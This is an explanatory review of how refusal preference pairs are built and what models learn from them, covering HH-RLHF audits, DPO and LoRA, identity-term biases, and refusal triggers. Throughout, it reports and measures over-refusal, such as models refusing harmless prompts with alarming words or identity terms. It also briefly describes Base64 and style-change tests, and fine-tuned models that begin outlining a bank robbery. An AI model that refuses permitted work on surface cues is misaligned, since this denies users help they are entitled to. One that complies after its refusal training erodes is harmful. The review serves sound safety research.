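# Safety preference pairs built from refusals and what models learn from them

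## Refusal preference pairs and how models are trained on them

Developers want chatbots to answer most requests and decline a few. One common way to teach this is to give a language model two answers to the same request, with a label on the better one. For example, a request might ask for help making a harmful computer virus. One answer declines, points out that viruses damage systems and that spreading them is illegal, and suggests learning about antivirus software. The other lists working steps. The training data labels the refusal *chosen* and the list of steps *rejected*. A refusal preference pair is a harmful request with two answers labelled this way.

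The refusal in this example is modeled on one in *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes small language models from Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. The refusal has two parts. The refusal statement is the stock sentence in which the model declines ("I cannot provide steps or guidance"), and the rationale is the part about damage and the law. Most training refusals seem to have this structure. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) checked 256 examples from an existing safety dataset, and most of the refusals among them began with a refusal statement followed by a rationale.

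After training on refusal preference pairs, a model can refuse nearly every harmful request in a test set, yet it may still be unclear what it has learned. It may have become better at recognizing harmful requests, or it may have learned to produce a stock sentence in response to a surface cue (a word, phrase or format that goes with harmful requests in the data but does not make them harmful). The model's behavior on the training pairs would look the same in either case.

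### Where the pairs come from

Some pairs come from human judgments. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with language models and try to provoke harmful replies, such as help with planning a bank robbery. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, so the other became the preferred reply in the pair. This gave about 44,000 comparisons. The researchers deliberately let the workers use their own intuitions about what counted as "harmful". When the researchers later labelled a sample of the data themselves, including helpfulness comparisons, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Since workers only had to say which reply was worse, the preferred one need not be a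 refusal. The next section looks at how often it is.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, gave their crowdworkers more guidance. Workers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and could call it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked two answers twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. In the paper's example, a question about how to become a serial killer, the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness and the complying answer ranks higher for helpfulness. The same two texts therefore form a refusal preference pair under the harmlessness ranking and the opposite pair under the helpfulness ranking. Both kinds of data are still used. *Suan* (2026) draws 50,000 pairs from the Anthropic collection and builds more from the safe and unsafe tags in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset from the Peking University project.

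Human labelling is slow, so many developers let a stronger model write the good answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested one such recipe in *More is Less*, in which every answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o counts as chosen and every answer from the model in training counts as rejected. The label depends only on which model wrote the answer, and nobody compares the two texts. Any difference in style between the two models therefore correlates with the label, which is one reason Wang and colleagues suspect that models learn superficial cues from such data.

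Li and colleagues had a related problem with human-written refusals. They first took the chosen answer from a collection of short ones, like "I am sorry, but I cannot answer this question for now." Their model assigned such text a low probability, and training toward it raised the refusal rate and made the model forget other things. They then instructed the model to refuse and used its own, longer refusal as the chosen answer, and they say the side effects went away. They give no refusal rates for either version, so I would treat this as practitioners' experience more than as a measurement.

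A judge model can also do the ranking. For the Japanese and English models in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers sampled four answers to each safety prompt from the model in training and had a larger model score them for safety from 1 to 5. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response. They kept a pair only if the best score was above 3 and the two scores differed by at least 1, and dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. For their 8-billion-parameter model, this left 1,193 safety pairs, under 1% of the 154,561 pairs in the preference set.

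Sampling both answers from one model removes the difference between writers, but it requires a model that still sometimes complies with harmful prompts. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) applied the approach to Apertus, another 8-billion-parameter model, and most harmful prompts produced no pair because the model never complied with them, which left no answer to reject. Harmful prompts yielded 5,088 pairs, compared with 53,184 from harmless prompts. The pairs from harmless prompts reverse the labels, with a helpful answer chosen and a needless refusal rejected, and are meant to limit over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

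### Three losses

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a number called the loss. The simplest loss for refusals uses no rejected answer. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model imitates one given answer $y$ to each request $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer (a word or piece of a word), $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next token. The loss falls as the model gives the refusal's tokens higher probability. The data can be very uniform. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes DirectRefusal, a set of 1,000 examples with the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", in the reasoning before every answer.

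Preference pairs allow a different kind of loss. A reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that the chosen answer $y^+$ beats the rejected answer $y^-$: it is $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

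$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 if the two answers score the same, 0.13 if the refusal is ahead by 2 points, and 2.13 if the refusal is behind by 2 points. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, a reward model could subtract ten points from every answer to a question about viruses without changing its loss. The scores therefore need not reflect how dangerous the request is. Once the reward model is trained, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

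Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. They start from the language model that would be the best possible compromise between reward and penalty. For that model the reward equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the request. That term is the same for both answers and cancels in the difference, so the log ratios can go straight into the Bradley-Terry loss. The result is direct preference optimization (DPO):

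$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

In this formula, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually the same model after SFT. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the method discourages departures from the reference; Li and colleagues used 0.1 and the developers of LLM-jp-4 used 0.5. Both formulas give the loss for one pair, and training averages it over the dataset. At the first step the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Each update then pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, with more force on pairs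 that the model still ranks the wrong way round. As in the earlier formula, the loss depends on a gap, here between the two ratios, and training can widen it in more than one way.

None of the three formulas contains a definition of harm. With the same DPO loss, swapping the labels in every pair would train a model to comply, and replacing the virus request with a request for a sonnet would train a preference for one kind of sonnet. Any notion of harm comes from the labeller, through the crowdworkers' intuitions, the 14 categories, or the instructions to a judge model.

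Lyu and Rahmani (2026) wrote down their labelling rules in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, which makes it unusually easy to see what training discards. A language model first records facts about the request and the answer, such as the topic and whether the user wants a procedure. Eight fixed rules then use these facts to assign one of five ranked verdicts. Refusing a request for a method on a sensitive topic is a "justified refusal", while refusing a historical question on the same topic, with no method asked for, is an "unjustified refusal". The answer with the better verdict becomes the chosen one. DPO receives only the two texts and their order, so the distance between the verdicts has no effect on the loss. A justified refusal paired with harmful compliance carries the same weight as a justified refusal paired with a half-answer.

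Models may still learn about harm. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about crime, poison and malware before it is trained on refusal pairs, and a few thousand examples might be enough to connect that knowledge to refusing, though the formulas don't show whether this happens.

### Low-rank adaptation

All of these losses can update every weight in the model, but that takes a lot of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$ the new matrix is

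$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. (In practice a constant also multiplies $BA$.) $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. The width of $B$, which is also the height of $A$, is called the rank. As *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out, the number of trainable values is the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8 that is 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 numbers, against 16.8 million in the full matrix, or 0.39%.

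In the experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets when the settings were right, even though the correction it makes is so small. This matters for safety because LoRA is a cheap way for a customer to adapt a finished model, including its refusals, to another purpose.

### Three tests

When harm and the surface cue occur together, we can learn little from a model's refusals about which one it has learned to detect. To find out, we have to test cases where only one is present, or alter the model and see how its refusals change.

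The most direct test uses harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A model that reacts to the word "kill" will refuse. *Lost in Refusal* (2026), for example, measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts per language from XSTest, a benchmark of such questions. A model that refused nothing would score perfectly on this test, so refusals of harmful prompts need to be measured too. Lyu and Rahmani report both. Before their training, the model refused 45.19% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 86.11% of 655 toxic prompts. After DPO on 465 pairs, it still refused 40.82% of the harmless prompts and 84.98% of the toxic ones, averaged over five runs. The gap between the two rates grew by about three points, so the model separated the two groups slightly better.

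The reverse test keeps the harm and changes the wording. The user asks for the same virus in an unusual style, or in Base64, a code that writes text as a string of letters and digits. If refusal depends on familiar phrases, the model should fail to refuse these requests. Scoring takes some care, because an answer without a refusal phrase is not necessarily harmful. Wang and colleagues scored answers to harmful prompts in two ways, by searching for stock refusal phrases and by having GPT-4o rate how harmful each answer was. For one Llama-2-7B model, after DPO on its own ranked answers, 66% of the attacks were successful according to the phrase search and 10% according to GPT-4o's ratings. Searching only for refusal phrases can therefore be badly misleading about how a model responds to unfamiliar requests.

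The remaining test is to train the model further on harmless, unrelated data and see whether it still refuses the same requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using SFT on harmless data and in most cases LoRA. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at first refused to explain how to rob a bank, but began to lay out a plan after 200 training steps on 1,600 general instructions. A version given the same amount of training on school mathematics problems still refused.

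Cao and colleagues show that models with weakened refusal can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, at least in the sense they could measure. On each original model they fitted a probe, a simple classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests using the model's internal activations, and they applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 versions. At the last token before the answer begins, however, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of only 38% of the original separation. A drop in the refusal rate therefore shows that refusal was easy to weaken, but finding out whether the model still separates harmful from harmless requests requires examining its activations. Even then, a probe picks up information that is present in the activations, whether or not the model uses it.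 These were also finished chat models that had been through a mixture of safety training, so the result can't be attributed to refusal pairs alone.

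## What the pairs in the Helpful and Harmless dataset contain

Anthropic published its crowdworkers' comparisons as the Helpful and Harmless dataset, often called HH-RLHF. It is a common source of safety preference pairs, but the chosen reply in those pairs is rarely a refusal. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 chosen replies from conversations where workers had tried to provoke harmful replies. Only 11.8% declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request.

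### How the two halves came about

The dataset has 160,800 training pairs. About 73% are in the helpful subset, where workers asked for advice or help with a task and picked the better of two replies. The other 42,500 or so are in the harmless subset, where the chosen reply is the one workers judged less harmful. The workers were not given a definition of harm.

Each conversation continued from the reply the worker had picked, so helpful conversations tended to improve as they went on, and harmless ones got worse. Bai and colleagues had workers pick the worse reply in harmless conversations to explore bad behavior thoroughly, but concluded that this had made it hard to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. A model can learn from these pairs what to avoid, but beyond the first turn it can learn little about how to answer a harmful request well. The researchers advised others to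 let workers pick the better reply.

The source of the replies probably mattered too. About 42,000 of the 44,000 harmless comparisons came from an early model without any preference training, which behaved much like an ordinary language model with a few sample dialogues in its prompt. Those pairs could contain a proper refusal only if that model wrote one.

The workers also had very different ideas of harm. Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the workers' prompts into ten clusters, including racist language, theft, drugs, violence and privacy. One cluster was "irrelevant", with questions such as whether time only flows forward. The dataset has no label for severity, so pairs about these questions count as much in training as pairs about violent crimes.

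### What the chosen replies say

Chehbouni and colleagues read 400 conversations to develop categories, then applied them to a random tenth of the harmless half. They accepted the workers' ideas of harm and checked only whether the chosen reply complied with the request.

In 44.5% of cases, the chosen reply was harmless because the model failed to answer and instead produced a string of symbols, repeated the question or said it did not understand. One worker asked for a list of perverse words, and the chosen reply was a blank placeholder for a word from the list.

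Another 43.7% of the chosen replies were harmful, and were chosen because the alternative was worse. In one conversation, a user posing as a detective wants to pin a murder on a homeless man. The rejected reply suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. The chosen reply asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to pick from.

The researchers labelled the conversations themselves, with one person per conversation. When they labelled 400 conversations a second time, agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The totals were similar, however. They counted 54 acceptable replies in the first round and 60 in the second, 184 and 183 unhelpful ones, and 162 and 170 harmful ones. Any single label is therefore uncertain, but the finding that refusals are a small minority seems reliable.

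If the 11.8% rate holds across the harmless half, it amounts to about 5,000 pairs. The number of refusal preference pairs is probably lower, since such a pair also needs a rejected reply that complies, and the audit did not check for that.

Pairs in which both replies are harmful may still be useful, because preference losses use only the order of the two replies. Ranking a bad reply above a worse one gives the model information about harm, arguably more than ranking a stock refusal above a list of instructions. Pairs in which the chosen reply fails to understand the question are a bigger worry, because they reward a failure that requires no knowledge of harm. Any method that begins with SFT on the chosen replies, as DPO usually does, also trains the model to imitate both these failures and the harmful answers.

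### Different words in each half

The halves also differ in subject matter. Frequent words in the helpful half include "oregano" and "squash", while the harmless half contains many slurs and words about crime. Chehbouni and colleagues ran a topic model on each half and found only one shared topic, a generic one about a human talking to an assistant. A model could therefore often predict from the subject alone which half a prompt came from, and so whether a deflecting reply was likely to be preferred.

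Some of these telltale words refer to groups of people. The researchers counted 50 identity terms from a list that Dixon and colleagues published in 2018. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless half, and "old", "young" and "American" more often in the helpful half.

### What models learned from the data

To see what models learn from the data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They picked these older models because none had been through extensive safety training, so any refusals would come from the dataset. Each model had one round of SFT on the chosen replies and then two rounds of DPO. They did this separately with the helpful half, the full dataset, and a filtered version that left out every prompt containing one of the 50 identity terms.

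Each model answered each of the 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest 25 times. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry".

| Model | Training data | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful half | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 61.24% | 33.74% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 49.18% | 23.18% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful half | 1.40% | 0.08% |
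| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 44.24% | 16.00% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 39.34% | 17.17% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful half | 0.98% | 0.13% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 62.54% | 25.95% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 59.30% | 21.41% |

Adding the harmless half made the models refuse often, where before they almost never did, and also made them less toxic. On a separate set of toxic sentence openings, GPT-2's chance of writing something toxic at least once in 25 tries fell from 54% to 16%. So the pairs move models in the intended direction, despite the many harmful replies on the chosen side.

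The refusal rates probably make the models look better than they are, though. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the outputs of GPT-2 trained on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful half, but often the model was apologizing for not understanding. It replied in much this way both to a question about the general process for liquidating a group of people and to one about how Skynet wiped out humanity in the *Terminator* films. It probably learned to do this from the harmless half, since 44.5% of the chosen replies that the researchers sampled from that half were failures. A search for "I'm sorry" can't distinguish such a reply from a real refusal. Replies also stopped at 50 tokens, so the search could miss a refusal that came late, or count an apology that the model would have followed with an answer.

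Even so, all three models refused unsafe prompts much more often than safe ones, so they had learned some difference between the two groups. The XSTest results alone don't show whether that difference was harm or vocabulary.

### Unequal refusal across groups

A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of vocabulary. The researchers took 25 safe XSTest prompts about nonsensical discrimination against real groups and put each of the 50 identity terms into each prompt. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the safe prompts about African Americans and 88% of those with "Hispanic", but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Only the identity term changes between versions, so a difference in harm can hardly explain the spread. "I don't understand" may be a fair reply to a nonsensical question, which could inflate all the rates, but it would not explain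 why they differ so much by group. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, the differences broadly follow how often the terms appear in each half, though they don't quantify this.

The filtered dataset, meant to test that explanation, left out 6,724 training pairs, about 4% of the total. With this dataset, GPT-2's refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell by 10.6 percentage points and OPT's by 4.5, while Pythia's rose by 1.2. GPT-2 also refused fewer safe prompts for almost every identity term.

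Refusals of unsafe prompts fell in all three models, by 12.1 points for GPT-2, 4.9 for Pythia and 3.2 for OPT. For GPT-2, the gap between the two refusal rates hardly changed (27.5 points before and 26.0 after), so the filtered data mostly made it refuse less overall. OPT's gap widened by about a point and Pythia's shrank by six. Part of the reason may be that the filter deleted whole pairs, which removed examples of hateful requests and of the replies that workers had found less harmful, along with the association between "Muslim" and refusal. The researchers say they never intended the filtered version as an improved dataset. The result fits the idea that identity terms cause some of the refusals, most clearly in GPT-2, but it doesn't show that a model without those associations recognizes harm any better.

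These models are also small and old, and larger ones may rely less on single words. However, some newer models still treat groups unequally. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared toxic prompts targeting different groups and found that various models refused some of them more readily than others. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that identity words alone can still trigger refusals of benign prompts, and that models often protect prominent racial and religious groups better than disabled people. After adjusting for how often each group appears in toxic prompts, it finds refusal gaps of at most 1.16% for Llama-3-8B and 2.16% for Teuken. These gaps are far smaller than the spread in GPT-2, although the prompts and the measure differ. Neither study traces the differences between groups to a particular training set.

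### Other datasets and later audits

The Helpful and Harmless dataset is still widely used. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, count more than 28,000 downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and more than 501 public reward models trained on it, as of October 2026. Researchers also use it with recent models, such as Qwen3-8B-Base in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026). Many users have little interest in safety. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the dataset and found that 16 used it, eight of them only to benchmark a training algorithm.

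The alternatives that Chehbouni and colleagues examined have some of the same problems. BeaverTails is larger, and its annotators did get a definition of harm, the 14 categories described earlier. Still, 45% of its preferred answers are labelled harmful in the dataset itself, and a classifier trained on the audit's labels classified 19% of the harmless answers as unhelpful. A small hand-made set in the BIG-bench benchmark did better, with 62% acceptable, 26% unhelpful and 12% harmful, but it has only 58 harmlessness examples and is meant for evaluation.

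In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to search 92,840 pairs from two datasets for those with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. Only 10,931, or 11.8%, qualified (the match with the earlier 11.8% is a coincidence). In PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4o-mini rated 82.2% of the chosen answers unsafe and only 2.1% of the rejected answers safe, so both answers were rated unsafe in at least 80% of the pairs. The labels may still be right about which answer was worse, so Kumar and colleagues' description of them as "effectively inverted" seems too strong.

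For the Helpful and Harmless dataset they report almost the reverse, with 6.6% of chosen answers unsafe and 87.2% of rejected answers safe. This is consistent with the 43.7% in the earlier audit, because their sample of 49,388 single-turn pairs is larger than the entire harmless half and so must include many ordinary requests for help, where both answers are usually safe. One of their examples looks like a plain labelling error. A user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, and the chosen answer is "Sure, what's your question?" while the rejected one is a refusal. Chehbouni and colleagues list the same question among the prompts that workers wrote to provoke harm.

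In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched all 160,800 training pairs for errors of this sort. They showed a language model one pair as an example and measured how it changed the model's confidence in the label of a similar pair. They then had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the pairs whose labels clashed with those of their neighbors. This confirmed 3,873 of 8,500 flagged pairs as flawed, including some in which the worker's label favors a harmful instruction over a safe refusal. The true number is probably much higher, because Gemini also judged 14.9% of randomly chosen pairs to be flawed. No human checked these verdicts, and on the dataset's test pairs, Gemini and two other AI judges all agreed only 48% of the time.

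Wrong labels of this kind may do less damage than expected. When Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the uncorrected data with DPO, the model agreed with the label on 71% of clean pairs but only 41% of the flawed ones, even though it had trained on both. It had apparently learned the pattern in the majority of pairs and applied it even where the bad labels contradicted it. Correcting the flawed pairs raised test accuracy only from 68.45% to 68.96%.

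But that correction does little to fix the problem that Chehbouni and colleagues found. Song and colleagues deleted only 974 pairs for having two faulty replies, whereas the 43.7% figure implies about 18,600 harmful chosen replies in the harmless half. In most of those pairs, the label is correct because the chosen reply is still better than the rejected one, so a search for wrong labels is unlikely to flag them.

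## How refusal becomes attached to wording in the prompt

GPT-2 learned from the Helpful and Harmless data to refuse harmless questions that named certain groups. Training on some requests had changed its behavior on others. How far such a change spreads depends on how similarly the model processes the two requests, which researchers can estimate from gradients.

### From one request to another

Suppose a developer uses SFT to teach a model to refuse a request $x$, which asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet. The gradient of the refusal's log-probability is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest, and the training step moves the weights that way, by $\eta$ times the gradient. But the model uses the same weights for every other request $x'$. The log-probability of the same refusal $y$ therefore changes there too, by approximately

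$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x') \approx \eta \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and sums the results. If refusing the two requests requires similar changes to the weights, the sum is large and positive, and the model becomes more likely to refuse $x'$ as well. If the changes have nothing in common, the sum is near zero. A request about opening one's own filing cabinet probably has a lot in common with the one about burglary, so the model may start to refuse it even if it never appeared in training.

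Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split this effect into factors. For a single token of the answer it is

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \, \mathcal{A}(x') \, \mathcal{K}(x', x) \, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the model's current prediction and the training answer, so it shrinks as the model learns the example. $\mathcal{K}$ compares how the model's outputs for the two requests depend on the weights, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts the result into log-probabilities. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to the first token of the answer, because earlier work found that this token largely determines whether a refusal follows. They treated the change on $x'$ as roughly proportional to $\mathcal{K}(x', x)$.

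The similarity between refusals also matters. In Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), SFT on 5,000 examples made the training answers more probable throughout training, even as replies to the wrong questions. The thesis explains this by two upward pushes on each answer, one from its own question and one from its similarity to other examples. Refusals should be an extreme case, since hundreds of training requests have almost the same answer and each pushes up the probability of the same few words.

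### Harmful and seemingly harmful prompts

Lu and colleagues trained three base models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, using SFT with LoRA. The training data was 20,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and 1,000 harmful prompts from the Helpful and Harmless dataset, each with a refusal written by GPT-4o. After training, the two larger models gave safe answers to more than 90% of harmful test prompts, and the smallest to about 75%. All three also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The refusal rates for harmful and harmless-but-harmful-sounding prompts rose together during training.

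The researchers also tracked refusal probability, the total probability that a model gives to a list of stock refusals such as "I apologize". On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it reached about 10% for an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms. This was one prompt on one small model, and refusal probability for the same prompt changed only slightly on the two larger models. The increase on the 1.5B model was probably not a fluke, though, because refusal probability also rose sharply on that model across 300 ordinary prompts.

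To explain the joint rise, Lu and colleagues estimated $\mathcal{K}$ between 25 harmful prompts, 25 seemingly harmful ones and 25 ordinary ones. The similarity between the harmful and seemingly harmful prompts started high and stayed about the same throughout training. SFT had therefore not taught the model to treat the two groups differently in this respect, and each new refusal example still affected both.

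This measurement has two weaknesses. The harmful and seemingly harmful prompts both came from XSTest, which contrasts safe and unsafe requests with similar wording, while the ordinary prompts came from Alpaca. Some of the similarity may therefore come from how XSTest was built. In addition, Lu and colleagues report only the size of $\mathcal{K}$. A large value means that training on one prompt strongly affects the other, but the effect need not be to make refusal more likely.

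Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, come closer to measuring the direction. For a seemingly harmful prompt, they define a margin $m$, the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. A training step on harmful prompts changes it by approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \eta \, (g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}}) \cdot \bar{g}_{\text{harm}}$$

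where $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ are the gradients of the SFT loss for the seemingly harmful prompt with each kind of answer, and $\bar{g}_{\text{harm}}$ is the combined gradient from the harmful prompts. Refusal gains ground if $\bar{g}_{\text{harm}}$ has more in common with $g_{\text{refuse}}$ than with $g_{\text{help}}$. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Chen and colleagues found that it does, and that the gradients of ordinary prompts had little in common with those of harmful ones. This could explain why a model still refuses seemingly harmful prompts when its training data includes correct, helpful answers to such prompts. The refusal examples pull in the other direction, and since their gradients are very similar to each other, the pull adds up.

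### Refusal triggers

Gradient similarity doesn't show which parts of a request matter. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for these parts in the training prompts. A harmful request usually contains a lot of harmless material. For example, someone who wants help with a fake testimonial video also mentions making a video, endorsing a product and needing help. Xue and colleagues call such material a refusal trigger if the model learns to associate it with refusal during training.

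To extract the triggers, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to remove the harm and keep the harmless content. They checked that GPT-4o would answer the new version, and tried again if it refused. One original request asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. Its trigger asks for the steps to open a filing cabinet and retrieve office documents "legally and securely".

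GPT-4o then reworded each trigger at three levels. Level 1 keeps all the people, objects and actions but may use different words, so the example is still about legal and secure access to the cabinet. Level 2 may drop one element, here the word "legally". Level 3 may drop several, which leaves "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment."

Xue and colleagues tested these requests on an "uncensored" version of Llama-3-8B, which complied with most harmful prompts before training. They trained it with SFT, once on refusals alone and once with harmless examples added. In the second case, they weighted the loss on refusals at 0.2 and the loss on harmless examples at 0.8.

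| Harmless request | Refused before training | After refusals alone | After refusals and harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.63% | 100% | 71.37% |
| Level 1, same content in other words | 3.23% | 100% | 70.56% |
| Level 2, one element dropped | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Level 3, several elements dropped | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

After training on refusals alone, the model refused nearly everything in this test, so the levels hardly differ. The results are more informative when training also included harmless examples. Paraphrasing a trigger then lowered the refusal rate by less than a percentage point, while dropping several elements lowered it by 26 points. The model therefore seems to react less to exact phrases than to the subject and the action, such as getting documents out of an office. Single words can matter too. *Refuse without Refusal* found this for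 "kill" and "steal" in a keyword experiment.

The table has no comparison with harmless requests unrelated to the training data. In another experiment, the same Llama-3 model refused 57.22% of the prompts in Koala, a collection of general chat requests, after SFT on refusals and Alpaca. If the weights were the same in both experiments, the model refused triggers only somewhat more often than general requests, and refused level 3 rewordings less often than general requests. Some of the 71.37% would then come from a general tendency to refuse that has little to do with triggers.

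Xue and colleagues also compared the activations that different prompts produced in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model had been trained with a variant of SFT in which each refusal follows a short, compliant-sounding opening, and the training data included no harmless examples. For each Koala prompt, they found the 5 to 20 triggers with the most similar activations at the last token, from the 15th layer onward. The prompts the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the prompts it answered were to theirs.

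This fits the explanation, but it is only a correlation, and there is a simpler reason to expect it. By the later layers, activations at the last token probably already reflect whether the model is about to refuse. This model refused nearly 95% of the triggers, so any other prompt it was about to refuse would have similar activations, whatever caused the refusal.

Work on a newer model suggests that resemblance to harmful prompts only partly explains needless refusals. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tasks such as translating a sentence about making chlorine gas. They compared the average shift in activations that accompanies needless refusals with the shift that accompanies refusals of harmful requests. At layer 17, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of only 0.41, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated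 directions. The shift for needless refusals also varied from task to task, and prompts that the model wrongly refused stayed close to other prompts for the same task. Maskey and colleagues could distinguish the two kinds of refusal from the first layer onward, but they warn that this may only reflect surface differences between the datasets.

### What happens when the similarity changes

Xue and colleagues and Lu and colleagues each offer a remedy for over-refusal that also tests the explanation behind it. If refusal triggers cause over-refusal, teaching the model to answer them should reduce it. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless examples built from the triggers and repeated the SFT on the uncensored Llama-3 model.

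| Test prompts | Before training | With 22,000 generic examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts refused** | | | |
| Koala, general chat requests | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| OR-Bench-Hard, seemingly harmful prompts | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| **Harmful prompts not refused** | | | |
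| Sorry-Bench | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.55% | 0% | 2.12% |

With about 1% as many harmless examples, the model refused far fewer harmless prompts, though still many more than before training. The rate at which it failed to refuse harmful prompts on Sorry-Bench also rose, from 1.36% to 7.95%. That increase may overstate the loss of safety, because Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases.

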